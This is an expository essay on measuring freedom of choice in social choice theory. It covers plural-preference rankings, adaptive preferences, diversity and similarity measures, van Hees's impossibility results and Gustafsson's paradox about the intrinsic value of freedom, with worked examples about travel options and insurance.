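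The choice of which preferences to list matters in cases like Sher's example of Ann, a citizen who would never criticize her government. If the government forbids criticism, Ann loses no freedom when the list contains only preferences she might come to have, but she does when it contains those of reasonable people in general. The second answer is more convincing, but it gives up part of the original explanation, since Ann has no use for flexibility.

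### From one preference to all of them

The best-option rule, set inclusion and the counting rule are extreme cases of the plural-preference approach. If the list contains a single preference, Foster's ranking is the best-option rule. If it contains every logically possible preference, his ranking is set inclusion, since any option missing from a set might be the one the person wants most.

Foster also offers a counting version that can compare any two sets. A set's score is the number of options in the universe, available or not, that it covers. A set covers an option if, on every admitted preference, it contains something at least as good. With the two preferences above, {train} scores 2 because it covers the train and crawling but not the car, which is better than the train on the second preference.

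| Option set | One preference (train, car, crawling) | Two preferences | All six strict preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| {crawling} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {car} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {train} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {car, crawling} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {train, crawling} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {train, car} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {train, car, crawling} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs settled without counting | 21 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

The first column of scores matches the best-option rule, and the last matches the plain count. The best-option rule suits an observer who knows the preferences exactly, and the plain count suits one who knows nothing about them, but most observers have partial information.

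Three of the six preferences are enough to reach the last column, provided that each option comes strictly first on one of them. With ten options, ten preferences out of more than three and a half million would be enough. Admitting a single preference for crawling therefore means that crawling adds to anybody's freedom, and admitting a few more eccentric preferences can reduce the measure to the plain count. How much the approach improves on counting depends on which preferences it excludes.

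### Who decides which preferences are reasonable

Costella divides the proposals for excluding preferences into two kinds. Substantive proposals set a standard for what it is reasonable to want. The standard may be objective, or it may depend on what the person could come to want, what their social group wants, or what a large enough share of the population wants. None of these standards is generally accepted, and some look arbitrary. For example, a rule based on shares of the population needs a threshold, and the idea of freedom doesn't determine whether it should be one person in ten or one in a thousand.

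The philosopher Constanze Binder has proposed a procedural test for which preferences are reasonable, based on the person's own identities or deeper values. If all of these rank one option at least as high as another, every reasonable preference must do the same. Where they conflict, the preference may go either way. Nobody else has to judge what is worth wanting, but Costella doubts that people always know how each of their values ranks the options. An outside observer would find this even harder to work out.

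Foster's ranking is still useful when people disagree about which preferences to list. If A ranks at least as high as B on a long list of preferences, it does so on any shorter list taken from it, though a strict ranking may become a tie. People who disagree can therefore combine their lists. The combined list will settle fewer comparisons, but each side can accept the ones it does settle. The counting version offers no such guarantee, since in the table {train} scores above {car} on one list and the same as {car} on the others.

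Puppe and Xu show that one can start from judgements about freedom instead of a list of preferences. They call an option essential to a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. They assume, among other things, that an option essential to a set is also essential to every subset that contains the option, and that removing all the inessential options together does not change the freedom offered. For any transitive ranking of sets that meets their conditions, there is a list of preferences such that an option is essential to a set exactly when at least one preference on the list ranks it first in that set. Theorists therefore do not have to decide which preferences are reasonable. But someone still has to judge whether the chance to crawl adds to a traveller's freedom, and people who disagree about whether it is reasonable to prefer crawling are likely to disagree about that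 too.

### Preferences that adapt to poor circumstances

People often stop wanting what they cannot have. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education, after which he comes to prefer farming. The ban reduces his freedom under the best-option rule if we apply his earlier preference, but if we apply his new one, {doctor, farmer} ties with {farmer} and he has lost no freedom. A government could thus restore its citizens' measured freedom by waiting until they no longer want what it has banned.

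Sen had raised a similar problem with measures of utility in his 1987 lecture. A disabled person who has come to terms with not being able to move about freely may be quite content, and a measure of contentment would then not show what the person cannot do.

Writers who favour reasonable preferences usually answer that Bob's adapted preference is not one of them. Foster's ranking does not require this claim. It can include Bob's new preference and still rank {doctor, farmer} above {farmer}, as long as at least one other included preference favours medicine over farming. A list drawn from reasonable people in general will include such a preference, but a list of the preferences Bob himself may come to have might not if his resignation is permanent.

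Costella offers another reply, which keeps Bob's own preferences as the basis. She proposes that an unchosen option contributes to self-expression if it meets three conditions:

- The person can compare it with their favourite.
- They are not indifferent between the two.
- It is not worse than the favourite by the light of every single thing they care about.

The last condition excludes options such as being beaten to death, which nothing Bob cares about would favour over a fulfilling life, but it does not exclude medicine. Costella reviews several accounts of adaptive preferences and finds that, on all of them, the person's underlying values still rank the options as before. Bob may now give more weight to the values that favour farming, or weigh them badly, but some of his values still favour being a doctor. The ban therefore reduces his freedom whichever preference one uses.

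One objection concerns a diner named Chris, who thinks steak tastes worse than noodles with tofu and is worse for animals and the environment. On Costella's test, the steak adds nothing to his self-expression, yet turning it down seems a good way to show what he stands for. Costella answers that refusing steak shows this only where other people eat meat, so the steak's value to Chris depends on the society around him. Costella in effect concedes that an observer may need to know other people's preferences as well as Chris's to decide whether the steak counts.

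The test also fails when adaptation goes deeper. Costella mentions a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect, because that society has shaped everything she cares about. Being able to wear a miniskirt may add to her freedom, but the test doesn't count it. Costella regards this as a separate problem from Bob's, but it still means the measure is least sensitive to the most thorough oppression. A list of reasonable preferences would do better here, as long as the same society did not draw it up.

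### Axioms that conflict

A ranking of all option sets must also rank the sets that contain a single option. When the list contains several preferences, this means combining them into one ordering of the options. Ryan points out that this resembles social choice, in which a group must combine its members' preferences, and that impossibility results are therefore not uncommon.

Suppose that a ranking of option sets by freedom settles every comparison, so that either {train} ≽ {car} or {car} ≽ {train}. In the first case, {train} offers at least as much freedom as {car} and at least as much as itself, so by composition {train} ≽ {train, car}. In the second case, {car} ≽ {train, car} by the same argument. Either way, one means of transport offers as much freedom as both. This contradicts the main idea of the plural-preference approach, that a traveller who might want either gains freedom by having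 both.

Foster keeps composition and accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled. Arrow held that a concept of freedom has no operational meaning unless it yields a complete ordering, and his ranking violates composition. Foster's numerical version of the Kamala example shows how. Film W is worth 5 in her dancing mood and −5 in her fighting mood, Z is worth −3 and 3, and Y is worth 0 in both. If the moods are equally likely, each film averages 0, so {Y} ties with {W} and with {Z}. But {W, Z} averages 4, because Kamala can watch W in her dancing mood and Z in her fighting mood.

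Arrow's ranking also violates the adding half of independence. {W} ties with {Z}, but adding Y to each gives averages of 2.5 and 1.5. Neither violation seems a serious fault, because options can complement one another, and scoring each option on its own leaves this out. A more practical difficulty is that the ranking requires everyone to agree on the probabilities and utilities, which Foster observes may be hard to achieve.

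### Essential options and circular rankings

Counting only the options that matter can also settle more comparisons. Puppe and Xu study the rule on which A ≽ B if and only if A contains at least as many of the options essential to A ∪ B as B does. With the two preferences about transport, the train and the car are essential to {train, car, crawling} and crawling is not. So {train, car}, which has two essential options, ranks above {train, crawling}, which has one.

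Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 rule is similar to Puppe and Xu's, but the two can rank the same pair of sets in opposite orders. The 1998 rule counts an option in A if it comes first in A on some admitted preference and would come first in B, if added to it, on the same or another admitted preference. An option can therefore count without ever coming first in A and B combined. Puppe and Xu construct a case with four preferences in which the 1998 rule favours a set of three options by three to two, while theirs favours the other set by two to one.

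Their own rule has a worse problem: it can rank option sets in a circle. They prove this with abstract options, but it can also be shown with ways of travelling. Suppose there are six: an express train, three slow trains on different routes, a car and a bicycle. Everyone prefers the express to all the slow trains. Some people would most like to drive and others to cycle. The rest put the express first but disagree about which slow train comes second.

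- The three slow trains beat {car, bicycle} by three to two, since each of the five comes first for somebody when the express is not available.
- {car, bicycle} beats {express} by two to one, since all three options are essential.
- {express} beats the three slow trains by one to nil, since nobody would take a slow train if they could take the express.

Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ordering, with ties allowed, can account for which options are essential. In effect, it must be possible to sort the options into tiers so that everyone prefers any option in a higher tier to any in a lower one, and within a tier every option comes first for somebody, whichever others are available. The train, the car and crawling meet this condition, with crawling alone in the lower tier. The six ways of travelling fail it because the car would have to share a tier with both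 the express and the slow trains, but the express has to be in a higher tier than the slow trains.

They call the result slightly discouraging but deny that it defeats the plural-preference approach, because the single ordering need not be anybody's actual preference. If, for example, the list contains every possible strict ordering, all the options share one tier and the rule just counts them, even for a person with a definite favourite. This reply shows that transitivity is compatible with many preferences, but not that real people's preferences sort options into tiers. The train example suggests that ordinary disagreements will not sort them this way.

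Foster's counting version avoids circular rankings because it gives each set its own score. The express covers itself and the three slow trains, so it scores 4, while the slow trains score 3 and {car, bicycle} scores 2. But the express ranks above {car, bicycle} only because it is better than three trains that a traveller who has only the express cannot take. If the list of conceivable options had included no slow trains, the express would have scored 1 and ranked below {car, bicycle}, although neither set would have changed.

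## The case for counting only options that differ

The express train's score depends on whether three slow trains count as three options or as one. The counting rule has the same trouble with cars. No-choice indifference makes {train} tie with {blue car}, since neither set offers a choice. Independence then lets us add a red car to both sets without disturbing the tie, so

{train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}.

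This is hard to believe, because someone with a train and a car can choose how to travel, whereas someone with two cars can choose only a colour. Van Hees (2004) recounts in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence. The red car is almost the same as something in one set and very unlike everything in the other, so there is no reason to expect it to add the same amount of freedom to both. In *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, Bervoets and Gravel (2006) quote a much older version of this idea from Thomas Aquinas, that although an angel is worth more than a stone, two angels are not necessarily worth more than an angel and a stone.

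Difference-sensitive rules give little or no credit for an option similar to one already in the set. Van Hees shows that the counting rule can be consistent with this idea only if all options differ from each other equally. Anyone who uses the counting rule is in effect assuming that a red car differs from a blue car as much as it differs from a train.

Not everyone agrees that similarity matters to freedom. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that the dispute may come from confusing freedom with freedom of choice, since a person can gain one without gaining the other. Using a distinction like this, one could say that a second car makes a driver freer but gives them hardly any more choice. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, contrasts disputes of this kind with disputes about inflation. People who disagree about how to measure freedom usually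 disagree about what it is, while economists who disagree about measuring inflation agree on what inflation is.

### How many options are there?

Garnett's fridge of identical cans raised what philosophers call the problem of individuation: a count depends on what we treat as a separate option. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares a person who has ten ways of walking to work with one who can either walk or cycle, each by a single route. If we count routes, the walker has ten options and the cyclist two. If we count means of transport, the walker has one and the cyclist still has two. The ranking reverses although neither person's situation has changed. Requiring the same level of detail for both people does not prevent the reversal, because each count already meets that requirement.

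Under a difference-sensitive rule, we can describe the options as finely as we like, provided that the rule discounts the small differences that a fine description adds. Splitting one walk into ten routes should then barely change the score.

### Groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, proposed the simplest rule of this kind. Under it, any two options are either similar or not. A set's score is the smallest number of groups we can sort it into so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. The two cars form one group and score 1, a car and a train score 2, and adding the second car to that set leaves the score at 2.

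In *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) set out the axioms behind the rule. They keep no-choice indifference and also require that adding an option to a set of similar options increases diversity if the new option is unlike at least one of them, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A further axiom, on merging sets, applies only when the merger increases the number of groups. Because this axiom is stated in terms of the quantity the theorem is meant to justify, the theorem supports grouping less strongly than the 1990 theorem supported counting.

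Similarity is not transitive, which complicates grouping. Suppose a traveller can go to Greece for one, two, three or four weeks, and two holidays are similar if their lengths differ by no more than a week. Each holiday is similar to the next, but one week is not similar to four. If we grouped all holidays linked by such a chain, the four would count as one option, while a set with only the shortest and longest would count as two. Adding the two middle holidays would then reduce measured freedom. Pattanaik and Xu avoid this by requiring every pair in a group to be similar, so both sets score 2.

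A rule that counts only options that differ must draw a sharp line between similar and dissimilar options. Van Hees objects that dissimilarity comes in degrees. A blue train is much more like a red bus than like a glass of wine. Yet if all three count as dissimilar, the rule assigns as much freedom to a choice between the train and the bus as to a choice between the train and the wine. When no two options are similar, the rule just counts every option.

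### The range of a set

Another approach treats options as points in a space and measures how much of it they span. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compares sets by their range, defined as the convex hull, the smallest region that contains the points and everything between them. Klemisch-Ahlert also studies how to settle conflicts between range and the number of options. The economist Rosenbaum proposes a related measure that uses only the distance between the two options furthest apart.

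Van Hees tests both ideas on freedom of speech, with opinions arranged from left to right. Suppose one country allows only the two extreme opinions and another allows these and many opinions in between. Their ranges are equal, so a ranking by range gives them the same freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express. But van Hees points out that many Western countries allow every opinion except those on the extreme right. A ranking by range gives them less freedom of speech than a country that allows only the two extremes. This seems a decisive objection to range as a complete measure.

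Bervoets and Gravel defend a version that needs less information. They doubt that anyone can say how many times further a chimpanzee is from a bee than a trout is from a salmon, although most biologists would agree that it is further. They therefore assume only that we can rank pairs of options by how dissimilar they are. They prove that a transitive ranking of sets must go by the most dissimilar pair alone if it satisfies three axioms:

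- It ranks two-option sets by how dissimilar the two options are.
- It satisfies weak monotonicity.
- If A is at least as diverse as each of B ∪ C, B ∪ D and C ∪ D, where B, C and D do not overlap, then A is at least as diverse as all three combined. The same holds for "more diverse".

In Bervoets and Gravel's example, a person can travel between two cities on foot or by bicycle, car or train, and foot and train are the least similar options. The pair {foot, train} therefore ties with the full set, which they admit is counterintuitive. They mention a refinement that breaks such ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair, and so on. This ranks the full set above the pair, but any set that contains both foot and train still ranks above any set that does not, however many moderately different options the other set has. This is because the third axiom prevents several medium-sized differences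 from outweighing one large one.

### Adding up distances

We need numbers to weigh many small differences against a few large ones. In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a formula under which each new option adds its distance from the nearest option already in the set. If the red and blue cars are 1 apart and the train is 10 from each, then {red car, blue car} scores 1, {red car, train} scores 10, and the set of all three scores 11. The second car adds a tenth as much as the train.

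However, the formula discounts each near-duplicate without limiting their combined contribution, so the individuation problem remains in a milder form. Twelve cars of different colours, each at a distance of 1 from all the others, score 11 and so rank above a car and a train.

The formula also needs the two largest distances among any three options to be equal. Otherwise, as Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity*, the total depends on the order in which we add the options. The cars and the train meet this condition (1, 10 and 10), but the holidays don't. If we start with one week, add two weeks and then three, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If we add three weeks before two, it is 2 + 1 = 3.

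Weitzman had a more general method for such cases, and Bossert and colleagues give a step-by-step version. We remove the option closest to the others, write down its distance from its nearest neighbour, and repeat until one option remains. Then we add up the distances. With the three holidays, we remove the two-week one first, at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour. The remaining two are 2 apart, so the total is 1 + 2 = 3.

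Nehring and Puppe object that, under Weitzman's general method, an option can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the holiday example, the three-week holiday adds 1 to {two weeks} but 2 to {one week, two weeks}, although the nearest alternative is a week shorter in both cases.

### Counting attributes

Nehring and Puppe's own approach gives a weight to each attribute an option can have. A set's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has, so an attribute counts once, however many options share it. In their example, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values.

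For the travel example, let being a car have a weight of 9, being a train 10, and being red or blue 1 each. The red car alone scores 10. Adding the blue car raises this to 11, and adding the train instead raises it to 20. These increases match Weitzman's distances because the attributes are nested, meaning that if two attributes share any option, one of them covers every option the other does. Nehring and Puppe prove that his formula holds exactly when attributes are nested. Their approach also removes the oddity about the holidays. An option contributes only attributes that the set lacks, so it can't add more to a set than it adds to a part of that set.

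The approach can also pick up differences that pairwise distances miss. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example, restated here with flats. A tenant cares about four features: a garden, a balcony, a lift and a garage. Two lists share three flats: one with none of these features, one with a lift and a garage, and one with a garden and a lift. The fourth flat on the first list has a balcony and a lift, and the fourth on the second has a garden and a garage. On both lists, every two flats differ in exactly two features, so a rule based only on those distances must rank the lists equally. But only the first list gives the tenant a choice about every feature, because no flat on the second has a balcony.

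Measuring difference by attributes requires a lot of information. Ten options have at most 90 distances between them, counting each direction separately, but 1,023 possible attributes, one for every group of options that might have something in common. Someone has to decide which of these attributes matter and how much.

Biologists have simpler indices of diversity, but these do not suit freedom. Many of them measure how evenly a population divides into types. On one standard index, a garage with one car and one motorcycle has 2 effective types. Adding eight copies of the car lowers this number to about 1.2, although nobody has lost an option. Nehring and Puppe distinguish this relative idea of diversity from an absolute one, on which adding a copy never makes a set less diverse. Anyone who accepts weak monotonicity for freedom needs the absolute idea.

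### How far a person must compromise

In 2010, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposed measuring freedom of choice by expected compromise. Someone who wants a particular option has to settle for the nearest one in their set, and the distance between the two is the size of the compromise. Expected compromise is the average of this distance over all possible options, whether or not the person can have them. The lower it is, the more freedom the set offers.

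Suppose the possible options are the two cars and the train. With {red car, train}, someone who wants the blue car has to compromise by 1 and no one else has to compromise, so the average compromise is 1/3. With {red car, blue car}, the average is 10/3. The measure also handles van Hees's example well. If there are eleven opinions, numbered from 0 to 10, a country that allows only 0 and 10 has an average compromise of about 2.3. A country that allows everything except 10 has an average of about 0.1, so it offers much more freedom of speech.

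| Rule | {red car} | {red car, blue car} | {red car, train} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Similarity groups | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest distance | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Weitzman's sum | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Weighted attributes | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Expected compromise (lower is freer) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Expected compromise violates no-choice indifference. The red car alone has an average of 3.7 and the train alone 6.7, because two of the three possible options are cars. If we listed twelve colours of car instead of two, the averages would be about 1.6 and 9.2. Adding colours to a person's own set changes the measure little, but adding them to the list of possible options changes it a great deal. How to individuate options therefore remains a problem, now including options that nobody has offered.

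### Diversity and valuation together

None of these rules depends on whether the differing options are any good, although weights on attributes can reflect their value. Gustafsson also developed a version of his measure that accounts for the value of the possible options. Fayard and colleagues' November 2025 proposal combines diversity with value for capability sets. They describe an option by how well the person would do on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

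To score a set A, they take the whole region of points that are no better on any dimension than some option in A. They call this region Aᴰ and add up the value of the points in it:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over all points a in Aᴰ.

Here v(a) is the value the person puts on a, and φ determines how much extra weight high values get. Exact duplicates and dominated options add nothing because the region already includes them. In their example, someone who can walk to work gains nothing from the option of hopping there on one leg. A near-duplicate that is slightly better on one dimension and slightly worse on another adds only a thin strip to the region.

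They illustrate the measure with two dimensions, where an option's value is the sum of its two levels. Set A contains one excellent but lopsided option, (10, 3). Set B contains eight options, from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each totaling 9. Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Weighting φ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of value | 74.0 | 83.95 | 83.55 | B |
| Value | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
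| Value squared | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |

Each set ranks first under one of the weightings. Fayard and colleagues regard this as a strength because φ is supposed to represent the person's own attitude to freedom. They leave the question of how to identify that attitude to later work, and until it is answered, whoever chooses φ can decide which set ranks first.

The last row is also awkward for a measure of freedom. A person with set A has only one option and so no choice, yet A scores higher than a set of eight options because the score counts everything worse than (10, 3), none of which is in A. The measure is more convincing as an account of how well placed a person is. It also distinguishes options only by welfare, so two religions that served a person equally well on every dimension would count as one option.

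### Van Hees's difficulties

Van Hees tried to repair the axioms instead of proposing a new score. He keeps no-choice indifference and restricts independence according to each set's distance from the added option. If two sets tie and we add the same option to both, the set further from that option should then rank higher, and if they are equally far from it, they should still tie. If one set already ranks higher and is at least as far from the new option as the other set, it should still rank higher after the addition.

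This seems to be exactly what we need to handle the cars and the train, but it leads to a contradiction. We can write the four holidays from before as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and define the distance from a set to an option as the distance from the nearest member of the set to that option.

1. {1} ~ {4}. Add 3 to both. It is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
2. Add 2 to both. It is one week from the nearest member of each set, so the lead persists and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
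3. Start again from {1} ~ {4} and add 2 to both. It is further from 4, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}.
4. Add 3 to both. It is one week from the nearest member of each set, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, and the proof does not assume that the ranking is transitive or complete. The two sets should surely tie, since each offers three consecutive lengths. But {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4} because its options are further apart, and the axiom preserves that ranking even after the two-week holiday fills the gap. Full independence had a similar fault, as the example of the two canteens with stale sandwiches showed.

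Measuring distance from the furthest member of the set leads to the same contradiction. Combining the nearest and furthest distances fails too if we assume five evenly spaced options and a somewhat stronger axiom.

Using the distances to all the members does give a consistent ranking, in which a set's score is the sum of the distances between all its pairs. But this rewards near-duplicates of extreme options. Suppose a traveller can already go away for 7 days or for 21. Adding a 14-day holiday, which is 7 days from each, raises the score by 14. Adding a 6-day holiday, which is 1 day from one and 15 from the other, raises it by 16. In the example of the cars and the train, adding the second car to {red car, train} raises the score by 11, while adding the train to the red car raised it by only 10.

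To exclude such results, van Hees adds an axiom under which an option far from everything in the set must add at least as much as one very close to something in it. If we measure an option's distance from a set by the sum or average of its distances from the set's members, this axiom conflicts with another of his, which ranks additions to a set by their distance from it. Every way he tried of measuring distance to a set led to an impossibility.

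He does not conclude that difference-sensitive measures are hopeless. Bossert and colleagues escape the contradiction by weakening independence further, applying it only when the added option is the one their procedure would remove first from each enlarged set. Nehring and Puppe avoid the contradiction by starting from attributes. But the results do rule out a small amendment to Pattanaik and Xu's axioms that would deal with the red car and leave the rest of the theory intact.

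### Where the distances come from

All these rules take similarity as given, whether as a yes or no, a ranking of pairs, a number or a list of attributes. Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity is a matter of objective judgement or social norms. For example, we can tell whether two political parties are similar by comparing their policies on tax, education, defence and other important issues. That works as long as people agree about which issues are important. A pacifist and a banker may not, and the measure will then depend on whose list of issues we use.

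Similarity can also be derived from preferences. Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as one when the person would be indifferent between them under every possible preference. They contrast this with Nehring and Puppe's attributes, which come from outside the model. Using only one preference would confuse indifference with similarity. Someone may be indifferent between the train and the car today but would prefer one to the other under other possible preferences, so the method counts them as different.

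However, this method treats two options as either fully separate or the same. If even one preference on the list of possible preferences ranks red cars above blue, the two cars are separate options, and the second car again adds as much to the plain count as the train. If we exclude that preference as unreasonable, we return to the dispute about whose preferences count. We could instead ask how many people care about the colour, or how much, but a measure of pure difference was supposed to work without that information.

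Bervoets and Gravel combine the two approaches in another way. They first discard every option that no reasonable preference would choose from a set, and then compare sets by the most dissimilar pair that remains. This prevents a set from scoring well only because it contains something bizarre, but they concede that it violates weak monotonicity. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a car, and then gains the option of a free taxi that every reasonable person would prefer to both. Only the taxi remains after the first step, so the traveller's set now ranks with sets that offer no choice.

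## Whether a worthless option adds any freedom

The traveller with the free taxi could still take the train or the car, though no reasonable person in that position would. The counting rule therefore ranks this traveller as freer than someone who can only take the taxi. Ranking the traveller among people who have no choice makes sense only if worthless options add no freedom. Whether adding such options to a set games the measure depends on whether the rule is right to count them.

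### Why a pointless option might count

Suppose the police in one town jail anyone who hops across the park on one leg, while the police in the next town don't. Nobody in either town wants to hop. But people in the second town can hop and then go home, so it seems natural to call them slightly freer. Anyone who measures freedom without regard to the value of options, as Carter does, has to agree.

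Cote reports that Carter also uses an example from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A prisoner who is suddenly freed is overjoyed, even with no particular activity in mind. This is good evidence that people value freedom in general, but weaker evidence about worthless options, because a released prisoner gains many good ones. The joy would be hard to understand if release gave the prisoner only options that nobody would ever take.

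The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends worthless options more directly. He thinks agency, which consists in making an impact on the world and settling facts about it, is valuable in itself. Someone who has ten options, rather than only the best one, can also turn down nine and be responsible for doing so. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Hurka's remark that such a person is "able to say no as well as yes". Costella values unchosen options for a similar reason, but her test counts an option only if something the person cares about would favour it.

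Tastes may also change. Carter points out that we do not know what ends we will have later, so we have reason to want a broad range of options now. An option that Jill might reasonably come to want is not worthless, so Carter's point is a reason to be slow to call options worthless, but not a reason to value those that really are.

A more radical argument is that no preference is unreasonable. On a view associated with David Hume, rationality requires people to be consistent but doesn't rule out any particular desire. Cote calls this the prevailing view in economics and philosophy, and quotes the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, who insists that people want independent choice whatever the consequences. Someone like that might buy the stale sandwich out of spite. Gustafsson replies that if no option is worthless, it is hard to explain why some additions so plainly seem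 to add nothing of value.

### Beheadings, gearboxes and pay cuts

Sen gives two of the best-known examples of adding a worthless option. He suggests that someone who already has several interesting lives to choose from gains no freedom from the added option of being beheaded at dawn. Similarly, a car buyer gains nothing from being offered a second car that matches one already on offer except for a defective gearbox, because she "could not possibly do better than she did earlier". Sen claims only that the buyer could reasonably judge her opportunities to be no better, and he adds that they are no worse.

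Peter Jones, a political philosopher, and Robert Sugden described a prisoner whose guards lock the cells every night. One evening the prisoner learns that the cells will now stay unlocked, but guards outside will shoot anyone who leaves. Under the counting rule, the prisoner has gone from one option to two.

Gustafsson's own example avoids the horror that may give examples with beheadings and gunfire some of their force. An employer tells an employee that she may keep her present salary or accept any lower one, and puts no pressure on her to take a cut. She ignores the offer. If Hurka is right, the offer makes her better off in one respect, because she can now refuse many lower salaries. Hurka might call the new options trivial, but a large pay cut would change her life a good deal. It is trivial only in the sense that she obviously shouldn't take it. The example is hard for Hurka to answer,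 and it also shows how easily an employer could enlarge an option set with worthless options.

### More freedom, but none worth having

One could compromise by saying that a worthless option adds freedom but no valuable freedom. Gustafsson grants that the employee's freedom of choice grows in some sense, and denies only that the growth has intrinsic value. Cote makes a similar distinction. On this view, the quality of a person's options affects how valuable their freedom is but not how much of it they have, because a measure of freedom should leave open whether more of it is better.

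It is consistent to hold that a worthless option adds freedom but that the added freedom has no value, but this compromise weakens the case for caring about how much freedom people have. If freedom is always worth having, as Carter's view suggests, the option of a pay cut must be worth something. If there are exceptions, someone has to identify them by judging how good the options are, which Carter wanted to avoid. A planner who accepts the compromise should acknowledge that adding worthless options increases freedom, but refuse to pay for them.

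To do that, the planner needs a measure of the value of freedom, and Cote proposes one:

value of a set's freedom = (diversity − 1) × total quality of its options.

A single option has a diversity of 1, so it scores zero. Cote rates an option's quality by how often people who had it as an alternative would be responsible for what they did instead. For example, someone who tells a white lie to avoid a broken arm is excused, but nobody can excuse a wrong by saying their only alternative was a free holiday in New Zealand.

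However, this formula rewards adding a worthless option if it is different enough from the others. Suppose a person can choose between two good careers, each with a quality of 1, which are so different that their diversity is 2. The score is (2 − 1) × 2 = 2. A beheading at dawn has a quality of about 0 but is nothing like either career, so adding it raises the score to (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. Adding instead a third good career that resembles one of the others, and so increases diversity by only 0.2, gives (2.2 − 1) × 3 = 3.6, so the formula ranks the beheading as the better addition.

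### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson thinks that no measure of the intrinsic value of freedom can succeed, because there is no such value. He argues that five conditions should hold if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, and proves that they conflict. In his order, with "better" always meaning intrinsically better, they are:

1. **The Value of Rational Diversity.** If a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}.
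2. **The Insignificance of Dominated Options.** Adding options to a set does not give it better freedom of choice if the set already contains something that every rational person must prefer to all of them.
3. **The Harmlessness of Expansions.** Adding options never makes the freedom of choice worse.
4. **The Parity of No-Choice Situations.** No one-option set offers better freedom of choice than another.
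5. **The Transitivity of Weakly Better Freedom of Choice.** If X offers at least as good freedom of choice as Y, and Y as Z, then X offers at least as good freedom of choice as Z.

Harmlessness and Parity closely resemble weak monotonicity and no-choice indifference, except that they concern the value of freedom rather than its amount.

The conflict appears when a person can buy an insurance policy, skip it, or get it free. Rational people may disagree about whether to buy it, but all of them must prefer getting it free to buying or skipping it.

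- By Harmlessness, {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}. By Insignificance, it is no better. The two are therefore equally good.
- By Harmlessness again, {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}. By Rational Diversity, {buy, skip} is better than {buy}.
- By Transitivity, {free} must then be better than {buy}, which Parity rules out.

Anyone who thinks freedom has intrinsic value must therefore reject at least one condition. If we apply the rules for ranking option sets to the value of freedom, the main views reject different conditions.

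| View | Condition rejected | Result in the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Insignificance | All three options together are better than the free policy alone |
| Plural-preference rules such as Foster's | Parity | The free policy alone is better than having to buy one |
| Counting only options that someone would choose from the set | Harmlessness | Adding the free policy to {buy, skip} makes the freedom worse |
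| Gustafsson's | Rational Diversity | No set offers better freedom than any other |

Gustafsson rejects Rational Diversity because it is the only condition of the five that implies any difference in value between sets. Without it, freedom of choice is useful only as a means. This is hard to accept, since Rational Diversity is only the claim that a choice is worth having when reasonable people could choose either option.

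Sen gives a reason to reject Parity. In his example, one person is ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which they would have chosen anyway, and another is ordered to read a matinee idol's reminiscences, which they would not have chosen. Both have lost freedom, but Sen finds it absurd to call them equally unfree. Gustafsson answers that neither has any choice, so Sen must mean a broader freedom to lead the life one would choose. Gustafsson's earlier measure, expected compromise, also conflicted with Parity, but he no longer accepts the idea behind that measure.

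Rejecting Harmlessness looks worse. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the free policy to the better of the other two options. People who reject Harmlessness must say that adding the free policy destroys a valuable choice between buying and skipping. The offer's only benefit is that slight improvement, which could hardly make up for the loss. Yet Gustafsson points out that it would be strange to call the person worse off overall for the extra offer.

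Defenders of worthless options reject Insignificance, but Gustafsson has a further argument against them. Gustafsson starts with one free policy and adds two more free ones that differ from it only in ways no rational person could care about. These near-duplicates add nothing of value. Gustafsson then makes each of them worse, until one is the policy that costs money and the other is no policy at all. Making options worse can't make the freedom to choose among them more valuable, so the final three options are no better than the single free policy.

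Cote disputes both steps. Even near-duplicates give a person a tiny say in how their life goes, and once two of the options have become worse, the choice makes a large difference. People do choose irrationally and are responsible when they do, so they can take some pride in choosing well. Gustafsson anticipates part of this reply, saying that only good attributes add to valuable diversity, because otherwise the lower salaries would add to it too. The two therefore disagree about whether being worse counts as a way for an option to differ.

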